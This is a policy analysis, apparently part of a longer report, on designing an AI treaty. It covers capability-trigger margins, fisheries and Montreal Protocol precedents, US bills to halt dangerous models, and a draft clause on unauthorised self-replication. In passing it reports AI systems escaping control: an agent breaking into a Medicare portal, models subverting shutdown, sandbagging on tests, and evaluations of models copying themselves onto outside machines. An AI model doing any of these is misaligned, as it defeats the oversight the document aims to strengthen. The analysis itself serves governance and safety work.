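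The contrast between AI and uranium is less sharp than the proposal implies. More enriched uranium does not make centrifuges work faster, but the steps towards weapons grade get easier, and going from 60 to 90 percent takes a small fraction of the total work. Iran's engineers also got better at enrichment with practice. Both effects mean that the time left before Iran could have weapons-grade uranium shrinks faster than a simple measure of progress would suggest. AI still differs from uranium because its improvements can speed up all later research.

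The proposal would let the overseeing authority tighten the limit, for example after someone leaked a more efficient training method. It would also allow more chips if the permitted model were weaker, since the breakout time might be the same as with a stronger model and fewer chips. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, and neither company would accept this willingly.

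Even that might not be enough. By the proposal's estimates, full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and models with public weights are six to eight months behind the leading models. Nobody can withdraw those weights, so a cheater who started from the best of them would be about 18 to 32 months from full self-improvement. Most of that range is below 30 months, the middle of the two-to-three-year target. Tight limits on chips would have to provide the remaining delay.

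### How far back to set the trigger

The same reasoning gives a formula for the safety margin. Suppose that a measured capability doubles every *d* months, and that detecting a breach, agreeing on it and stopping the work take *L* months altogether. In that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), so the trigger has to be at or below

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(L/d).

One possible measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon on software tasks had doubled roughly every 4.3 months since 2023. If we round *d* to four months, a one-year margin contains three doublings, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the danger level. A two-year margin contains six doublings, so the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth.

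If governments decided that a model was dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours), a one-year margin would put the trigger at 20-hour tasks. A two-year margin would put it at two and a half hours, which the best models had passed by the end of 2025.

The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. The table also includes a two-month doubling time, because METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though on a different measure. In the last row, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, a simple version of the feedback that the proposal describes as a risk.

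| Doubling time | One-year margin | Two-year margin | Three-year margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months, constant | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/512 |
| Two months, constant | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 1/262,144 |
| Four months at first, then 10 percent shorter each time | About 1/10 | About 1/400 | About 1/4,000,000 |

The bottom right-hand figure shows why a long margin is hard to define once AI speeds up its own development, though it isn't meant literally, since shortages of chips, data or ideas would eventually slow such growth. For comparison, Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer would have lasted about ten months at the ninefold yearly growth in the company's own example.

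The formula assumes that the parties know the danger level. If the measure doubles every four months and they set that level eight times too high, they lose the entire one-year margin. The formula also assumes that the tests still work near the trigger and that the danger grows in step with the measure, which is doubtful when the test covers software skills and the worry is biological weapons. Any interval between tests adds to *L*, because a model may cross the line the day after a test.

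The formula may be too strict in one respect, because it is based on progress continuing at full speed until the halt. If a limit on chips lengthened the doubling time to eight months, a two-year margin would require a trigger at one eighth of the danger level instead of one sixty-fourth. Treaty violators would probably also have fewer chips and researchers than today's leading companies.

*L* is the most uncertain quantity because it depends on politics. METR's view of Anthropic's July models took sixteen weeks to appear, and the Iran deal's full dispute procedure would add up to 65 days. Together these delays come to just under six months, so the trigger could sit at a little over a third of the danger level. But if governments took as long as they did over Iran, from July 2019 to September 2025, capability would double more than 18 times while they waited. The trigger would then have to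 sit below 1/300,000 of the danger level, which would rule out practically every model in use.

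## Fishing limits and ozone controls that change with measurements

The Iran deal combined fixed limits with one drastic penalty, and the parties took six years to use it. Some fisheries agreements adjust more often and in smaller steps. Governments agree on a formula, scientists measure the stock, and the permitted catch rises or falls with the result. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a majority of parties can tighten the limits for everyone after a scientific review, though no formula sets the change. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, because its first limits would soon be out of date.

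### How a harvest control rule works

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, for turning an estimate of a fish stock's size into a permitted catch. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises governments around the north-east Atlantic. ICES recast its advice as such a rule in 2009, according to the journal article *ICES advisory framework 1977–2012*.

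The rule depends on the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. If the spawning stock is at or above a trigger size, boats may fish at the target rate, which scientists expect to give the largest catch the stock can sustain. If the spawning stock is smaller, the rate falls in proportion:

fishing rate = target rate × spawning stock ÷ trigger size.

ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) gives a worked example. The target rate was 0.191, meaning that boats take about 17 percent of the adult fish in a year. The trigger was 4,119,337 tonnes, and ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2,740,823 tonnes, or about 67 percent of the trigger. The permitted rate was therefore about 67 percent of the target, or 0.127. This reduced rate gave a 2026 catch of 299,010 tonnes, compared with 435,390 tonnes at the full target rate.

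ICES derives the trigger from a lower limit of about 3.07 million tonnes, the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. It sets the trigger 34 percent above that limit to allow for measurement error, so a stock estimated to be exactly at the trigger has only about a 5 percent chance of being below the limit. This safety margin allows for uncertainty in the measurement, while the one in the Iran deal allows for the time a response takes.

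Mackerel had fallen below the lower limit too, so a stricter step applied. To give the stock an even chance of being back above that limit in 2027, ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 70 percent less than it had advised for the year before.

The size of the stock was uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.8 million tonnes, so it might not have been below the limit. ICES used the central estimate anyway. Governments that agree in advance to use the central estimate don't have to settle who carries the burden of proof each time the evidence is ambiguous.

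The proportional part of the rule also makes measurement disputes less important, because a 1 percent error in the stock estimate changes the permitted rate by only 1 percent. At the stricter step, however, a government that could argue the stock was just above the lower limit would gain more than 100,000 tonnes of permitted catch.

### North-east Atlantic mackerel

ICES only advises, and governments decide what their fleets may catch. For several years the states that fish for mackerel agreed that the total catch should match ICES's figure, but they could not agree on how to divide it. Each then set its own quota, and the quotas added up to far more than the agreed total. ICES calculates that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39 percent since 2010.

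| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174,357 | no figure | about 397,000 (expected) | about 130% |

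Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11%* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, gives the expected catch for 2026 and explains how the dispute began. As the sea warmed in the early 2000s, mackerel moved north into Icelandic waters, where they had been almost unknown. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008. The Faroe Islands soon followed, and the countries that already fished for mackerel would not give up enough of their shares to make room.

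The spawning stock fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to about 3 million in 2025. Excess fishing explains only part of the decline. By ICES's current estimates, fleets stayed below the target fishing rate every year from 2009 to 2021, although their catches exceeded the advice given at the time. But the number of two-year-old fish entering the stock fell by about 90 percent between 2012 and 2023, and fleets kept catching roughly a million tonnes a year until 2023. The fishing rate passed the target in 2022 and reached 0.27 in 2024. A harvest control rule is meant to prevent such heavy fishing from continuing as a stock shrinks. The states had a rule available, but no agreement required them to follow it.

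For 2026 they disputed the advice as well as the shares. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice* reports that most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, rejected the European Union's call to follow the advice. In December 2025 Norway, Britain, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, which is the result of the proportional formula without the stricter step. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* quotes the Faroese government as saying this was "in accordance with ICES' Fmsy principle". The total does follow the first step of the rule, but not the second. When a rule has two steps, a party can apply only the more convenient one and still say that it is following the science.

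The four governments did agree on their own shares, which add up to 79.45 percent in the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). That left about 61,000 tonnes for everyone else, including the European Union. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, more than the entire remainder. The fisheries commission responded by capping Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes from 28 August 2026. Other members also may not refuel boats carrying Russian catches above the cap, or take fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The cap could have a large effect, since Russia used to take around 90 percent of its mackerel in those waters.

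ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027 because the spawning stock was back above the limit for stock size (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). The chair of a Scottish industry group said that this "vindicates the decision-making process" behind the 2026 catch total (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). That claim is weak because ICES had found about twice as many fish over two years old as it expected, and those fish hatched before anyone set the 2026 total. The states were also on course to exceed that total by about a third.

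The four governments sensibly used their agreement to ask ICES to test a range of long-term rules. They also asked it to simulate what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice, which is a realistic scenario given their record.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Governments manage Atlantic tuna through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT). In the text of its 2022 procedure for bluefin, ICCAT (2022) concedes that it "often had difficulties" in deciding catch limits from scientific advice. Under the procedure, a formula sets the limits for the eastern and western Atlantic every three years:

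1. Scientists take five measures of abundance for each area, such as aerial surveys, counts of larvae and the catch rates of longline boats.
2. They combine these into one index, with more weight on the more reliable measures, and average it over three years.
3. They multiply the index by a fixed factor to get the catch limit. Below a certain level, the limit falls with the square of the index, so half as many fish means a quarter of the catch.
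4. They restrict the change from the previous period to a rise of at most 20 percent or a fall of at most 35 percent.

The restriction on changes gives fishing businesses some stability but would slow the response to a collapse. ICCAT accepted this compromise after scientists simulated the procedure over thirty years, 48 times for each of 48 models of how the stocks might behave. It wanted at least a 60 percent chance of healthy stocks and at most a 15 percent chance that either stock would fall dangerously low. Every year the scientists also check for "exceptional circumstances" that the simulations did not cover, and these can suspend the formula.

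The procedure has worked fairly well. In November 2025, ICCAT (2025) raised the eastern limit by 19.3 percent to 48,403 tonnes, the highest figure its scientists had recommended, according to the industry association Europêche. But bluefin had already recovered under strict quotas adopted around 2010, so the formula has never required a deep cut.

The formula did produce a small cut in the west, but the governments avoided it. According to the western plan they adopted at the same meeting, ICCAT (2025), the formula produced 2,568 tonnes, about 6 percent below the previous limit. The governments set the limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, a rise of 13 percent. An earlier text had said that a catch of up to 120 percent of the formula's result would not count as an exceptional circumstance. The new limit is exactly 120 percent of that result, so the governments used a tolerance meant for overshooting to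 set the limit itself. They promised to follow the formula "strictly" from 2029.

Even so, the dispute was over about 500 tonnes, while the mackerel states exceeded the advised catch by hundreds of thousands. One reason is that the western tuna states have also agreed how to divide any total catch. The United States, for instance, gets 54.02 percent of a total below 2,413 tonnes and 49 percent of one above 2,660. If a country exceeds its quota, the excess is deducted from its quota the following year. If it exceeds its quota two years running, the deduction is at least 125 percent of the excess, and the country may face import restrictions. The Iran deal had no small, early penalties like these.

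Governments that have agreed on shares can still disagree about which catches count. In 2026, the United States told ICCAT that it planned to report catches by recreational anglers without counting them against its quota. The European Union objected that the limit was based on all the fish that die, whoever catches them. ICCAT has no agreed shares for yellowfin tuna, and catches have exceeded the limit for twelve years. Governments again failed to agree on shares in November 2026, as Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*.

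### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

Under the Montreal Protocol, three standing expert panels assess the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of ozone depletion, and the technology and economics of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties, not the panels, decide whether to change the controls, and they must review them at least every four years in light of the panels' reports.

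The parties can then adopt an "adjustment", which changes the limits or dates for a chemical the treaty already covers. A party has to propose it six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, and it binds every party without new ratification, including those that voted against it. ICCAT's convention is weaker on this point, because a government that formally objects to a decision is not bound by it.

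In 1987 developed countries promised to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties added hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, and the United States ratified that amendment six years later.

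The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule probably still matters, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

Several things made it easier for governments to give up their veto. Each country made cuts from its own past level, and the goal later became zero, so the parties did not have to divide a total among themselves. Developing countries had ten extra years and a fund to help pay for the change. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out brought little advantage.

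Scientists can check whether ozone controls are working by measuring gases in the atmosphere, without relying on what governments report. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

### Russia and the word "negotiate"

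The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide everything by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider a mandate to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that most of the governments that spoke backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but gives a detailed account of how the text changed. The majority first gave up "protocol" for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly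 objected to both terms, and both were gone by half past three. The final text commits the parties to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might be seen as falling short (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Talks will continue for two more years, and Russia or any other party can then block the result.

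A two-thirds vote could have started negotiations, but no majority can make Russia ratify a new treaty. Countries that wanted to ban landmines and cluster bombs negotiated separate treaties outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule can bind a reluctant country only because that country accepted the rule when it joined, and it can still withdraw on a year's notice.

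### What an AI treaty could borrow

Montreal's distinction between adjustments and amendments would suit an AI treaty well. The parties could change a compute limit or replace an outdated test by vote, while a new category of dangerous capability would need ratification. But the United States and China would each probably insist on a veto. A treaty could give them one and still become stricter over time if its limits tightened automatically unless the parties agreed to stop the tightening. For example, a compute cap could fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep up with better algorithms. A country that vetoed a change to this schedule would leave the stricter limit in place.

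Governments could also use ICES's method of allowing for measurement error in AI commitments. If they considered a doubled pace of AI progress dangerous and set their safety margin as ICES does, the uncertainty in METR's study of Anthropic would put the trigger at a measured speed-up of about 1.5 times. METR's central estimate of 1.9 would already exceed that. But this margin covers only the statistical error within one index, and governments have no shared measure of dangerous AI.

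When fisheries scientists at ICES review their methods, they do so separately from the annual advice and recalculate the reference points during the same review. In 2025, a new assumption about natural deaths raised both the estimated mackerel stock and the trigger. An AI treaty could likewise require anyone who replaces a test to recalculate the threshold, so that the new test does not loosen or tighten the limit without anyone noticing.

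The tuna and mackerel cases suggest that negotiators should agree on each country's share before they need it. If a treaty capped the total computing power for training, negotiators would have to divide it among countries and leave a way for newcomers to join. Iceland had almost no mackerel fishery in 2005 and one of the largest three years later, and a country could enter frontier AI just as quickly. A complete halt would avoid having to set shares, as the CFC ban did, but the leading countries would give up far more than the others.

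Gradual responses are harder to apply to AI. A fleet can cut its catch by a third, but a company can't sensibly release part of a model that helps people make biological weapons. Proportional rules fit the inputs to AI, such as chips and training compute, much better than they fit a particular dangerous capability. Anthropic suggests milder duties at earlier thresholds, which would make the response to a capability more gradual, but the last step would still be a halt.

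An AI treaty would need far shorter timetables. If capabilities double every four months, they would double nine times during ICCAT's three-year cycle and twelve times between Montreal's four-yearly reviews. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because a government cannot undo the release of a dangerous model's weights by tightening its rules the following year. States that fish mackerel ignored the advice for more than a decade, but the stock can probably still recover if they fish less. The ozone layer is recovering over several decades.

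## United States bills that would let the government halt a model

A government that promises in a treaty to halt a dangerous AI model needs the legal power to stop the company that owns it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The treaty itself may not give the government that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that a presidential order cannot replace that law.

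The US government currently relies mostly on requests to developers. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June order that asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Foreign governments could hardly rely on the framework while it is unpublished.

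Members of Congress have proposed four stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw some systems.

### A power to halt and a duty to halt

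Officials with a power to halt a model may choose whether to use it, while officials with a duty must halt the model once the trigger is met. The difference matters most when they would rather not act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. So if Congress gave the commerce secretary only a power to halt a model, probably nobody could make the secretary use it. But courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires.

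US law already has some duties of this kind. One forbids the FDA to approve a colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The agency acknowledged in 1990 that the dye Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, but did not withdraw permission to use it in food until January 2025, after a petition from campaigners. The duty eventually forced the agency to act on a trigger it considered a poor sign of danger, because it thought the tumours came from a process that does not occur in humans.

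A treaty promise to halt a model therefore needs a domestic law that requires the government to act by a deadline. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for instance, would oblige states to ensure that a developer paused. If Congress only authorized a halt, US compliance would depend on who was president. A requirement could force an expensive halt over a false alarm, and Congress often softens such requirements by letting the president waive them in the national interest. But a waiver would give the United States an escape clause that the other parties had not accepted.

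A licensing system avoids some of this difficulty because a model stays off the market until officials approve it. If they do nothing, the halt continues. But requiring a licence only for release does not stop a company from training the model or using it internally.

### How the bills compare

| Bill | Trigger | Who judges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | A model seems unacceptably dangerous; for emergency orders, a "serious and immediate danger" | Government evaluators test inside the company, and the commerce secretary decides | Power to block release or order an emergency halt |
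| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Independent organisations verify the model, and the government decides on approval | No release without approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government considers a model dangerous | Independent organisations verify the model, and the government decides whether to block it | Power to block the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system is superintelligent or shows a "precursor" trait | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with courts deciding criminal cases | Prohibition, with criminal penalties |

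The first and third bills give the government the power to halt a model. MONITOR makes approval compulsory, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The superintelligence bill comes closest to creating a duty to halt, because its prohibition applies without an order, though prosecutors would normally still decide whether to bring a case.

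Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills they compare. Its tests would come before both internal and external deployment, so they could have applied to the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. That agent was an internal system, so a licence required only for release would not have covered it. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could help a victim such as the Australian government recover its costs, but it would not stop the model.

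SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit the pace of AI research by requiring companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The centre could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be much easier to enforce.

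The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a government secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The revised act has no binding federal safety standards, so it is harder for a company to predict what would get a model blocked.

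In all three, the executive branch makes the final judgement. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre have begun reporting informally to a White House office. That might help a president respond quickly, but it would give a treaty partner reason to doubt a finding that an American model was safe. The partner would have the same reason to doubt findings by SAFE's evaluators, even though they have better access.

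### Emergencies come too late for a safety margin

SAFE's emergency orders would be available almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If capabilities double every four months, they would increase roughly 23-fold in that time. Until those measures were in place, the treaty would have to rely mainly on the emergency orders.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the power to halt a model as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This is a sensible limit on a drastic domestic power. However, a treaty with a one-year safety margin would require a halt while a model was still well short of the danger level, and a company could plausibly argue in court that a danger a year away is not immediate. Congress would need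 to specify that meeting a treaty's trigger is sufficient grounds for an order.

A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated among lawmakers would make the problem worse. It would let the government prohibit the release or use of a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). These thresholds define the harm more precisely than a phrase like "unacceptably dangerous", but someone still has to predict it. Foreign governments might also find a judge more credible than a cabinet secretary. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous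 release than it is today.

In July, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill with an earlier trigger. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials could act on a dangerous capability before anyone was about to use it. But the bill would still only allow officials to act, not require them to, and they would have to decide what counted as catastrophic.

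### Precursor traits as triggers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put capability triggers into law. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them, and the ban on deployment would include internal use.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both traits are capabilities, but investigators could use a system's behaviour as evidence of them. The Medicare breach might show the hacking trait even though it did little damage, whereas the scientists' red line from Beijing required an ability to cause serious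 harm.

The research trait has no number or baseline, so a prosecutor could apply it at Anthropic's threshold or wait for OpenAI's much higher one. Reason grants that people could debate whether METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic would qualify, but argues that the word "automate" already covers today's models because it appears without an adverb. That is true only if automating part of the research is enough, in which case the bill would also cover 2010s software that searched for better neural network designs. If a system must automate the whole process, current models may not qualify, since people at Anthropic still direct the research.

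It is much harder to argue that the hacking trait excludes existing systems, since OpenAI has released Astra, which it rates Critical for hacking.

The main definition could also cover current models. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a court took a similar view, the permanent ban could apply to a model already on sale. Because the definition includes systems that are easy to modify, a developer also could not escape the ban by adding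 safeguards that users can remove.

### The sponsors' answer

The objection that the bill would cover existing systems is therefore largely right, and Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, do not seem to dispute it. When they introduced the bill, one reason they gave for it was that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

Their summary suggests that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from such models, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and would supervise the destruction only of superintelligence. A company might thus be able to keep a modified version of its model. This could work for a few specialised hacking skills, if developers found a reliable way to remove them. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because it draws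 on the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

If existing models already meet a bill's trigger, the bill works as an immediate halt, much like MIRI's proposed agreement. Legislators may reasonably choose this if they decide that current models are too dangerous to allow, but the bill then loses its appeal to people who doubt that the danger has arrived. It also needs a transition period, because anyone with a copy of a powerful public model might otherwise possess it illegally the day the bill takes effect.

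Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. According to Reason, criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That would discourage companies from ignoring warning signs, but a developer that tested its model thoroughly might produce the evidence against itself. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting developers that promptly report a trait and stop work.

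Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement. He thinks it might attract Republican support. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it, so the narrower bill would still need a way to measure it. Casar's proposed condition for lifting the restriction, "until we have better control on the situation", is no easier to measure.

### Appeals and permission to resume

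SAFE's sponsors promise due process. Under general US administrative law, a company can usually challenge an agency's final order in federal court and ask a judge to suspend it during the case. If the judge agreed, training could continue while the United States was supposed to be enforcing a halt. A law written to carry out a treaty should therefore keep the halt in force during an appeal. It should also give the court a short deadline, because a company might otherwise lose months of work to a mistaken finding.

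The superintelligence bill would pause advanced development until the new department was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would therefore end when the government was ready, which has little to do with whether a model is safe. Congress could prolong the pause by failing to fund the department. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment after the pause. The ban on superintelligence has no end date.

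Aviation offers a more specific model for resuming work. After two crashes, the US regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, once it had approved changes to the software and pilot training. But the regulator was not required to ground the aircraft, and it acted two days after China did. A treaty would have to allow for similar reluctance from the home government of any leading AI developer.

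### Where the bills stand

None of the four was law in early December 2026:

- SAFE is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.
- Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service.
- FRONTIER began in July as a bill with three sponsors from each party. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has put forward the revised version and is still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her.
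- Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence bill in September. Cappelletti gave it long odds in a Congress under Republican control.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

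Democrats will then control Congress, which should improve the prospects of most of these proposals. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, the same share the Senate needs to approve a treaty.

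## A draft clause on AI systems that copy themselves

Any law that enforces a treaty depends on the treaty's wording, so a full draft of one red line follows. It covers AI systems that copy themselves to outside computers without authorisation, which the scientists in Beijing put first on their list.

Not everyone would draw a red line at self-replication. Karnofsky left it out of his six tripwires. He wanted capabilities with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and he dropped some candidates when another tripwire could give early warning of them. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 study arguing that the ability to copy itself does not make a system dangerous, and that its goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more. But copies are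 hard to recall once they are loose, and a copy on a stranger's computer gives rival governments more definite evidence to examine than a doubling in the pace of research does.

### How researchers test for self-replication

*RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running outside human control. The institute tests these abilities separately. A model that lacks one probably can't replicate, but a model that has all four might still fail to combine them.

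In the first results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that success on 11 of the evaluations had risen from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. Models were better at acquiring resources than at installing copies and keeping them running, and all the tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), combines five tasks into one score and sorts models into levels. These levels would suit a treaty with graded duties, though a high overall score could hide the one ability a model still lacks.

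Newer tests cover the whole process. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and stronger models can complete it in simplified tests. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but not the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the target machines without passwords.

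Replication is not among the headline tests of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 both summarise those tests under chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment. This fits the company's 2024 decision to demote replication to a checkpoint.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating predates the GLM-5.2 result. They also warn that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. A treaty commitment that depended on such a test might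 therefore never be triggered.

### The draft

The following text is an illustration. It comes from no existing or proposed treaty, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. Unauthorised replication occurs when an AI system installs a working copy of itself, or of a model derived from it, on a computer outside its operator's own systems, and either the operator or the computer's owner has not agreed. A working copy includes the model's weights and can run without the developer's servers. It does not matter whether a person told the system to copy itself.
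2. Each Party shall ensure that its developers test every model that performs at least as well as the reference model in the Annex, whatever its size. They shall test it before it first has access to the internet, before any release, and every three months while it remains in use. They shall keep it off the internet during tests. They shall also keep logs of its activity for two years and search them by methods the Panel approves.
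3. A first alarm occurs when a model replicates from start to finish on a simulated network at least once in ten attempts. The capability trigger takes effect when the Panel finds that the model has also done so in a second test, with different tasks, ordinary security measures and twenty attempts. The Panel may make the same finding if the developer withholds evidence, or if there is good evidence that the model underperformed deliberately.
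4. The behaviour trigger takes effect when the Panel confirms, from a recovered copy, logs or equally strong evidence, that unauthorised replication has occurred outside a simulated network.
5. Each Party shall ensure that its developers carry out the responses in the Schedule. If a model's weights are already public, the Party shall instead stop the hosting of those weights in its territory. After any confirmed event, all Parties shall share what others need to find and remove the copies.
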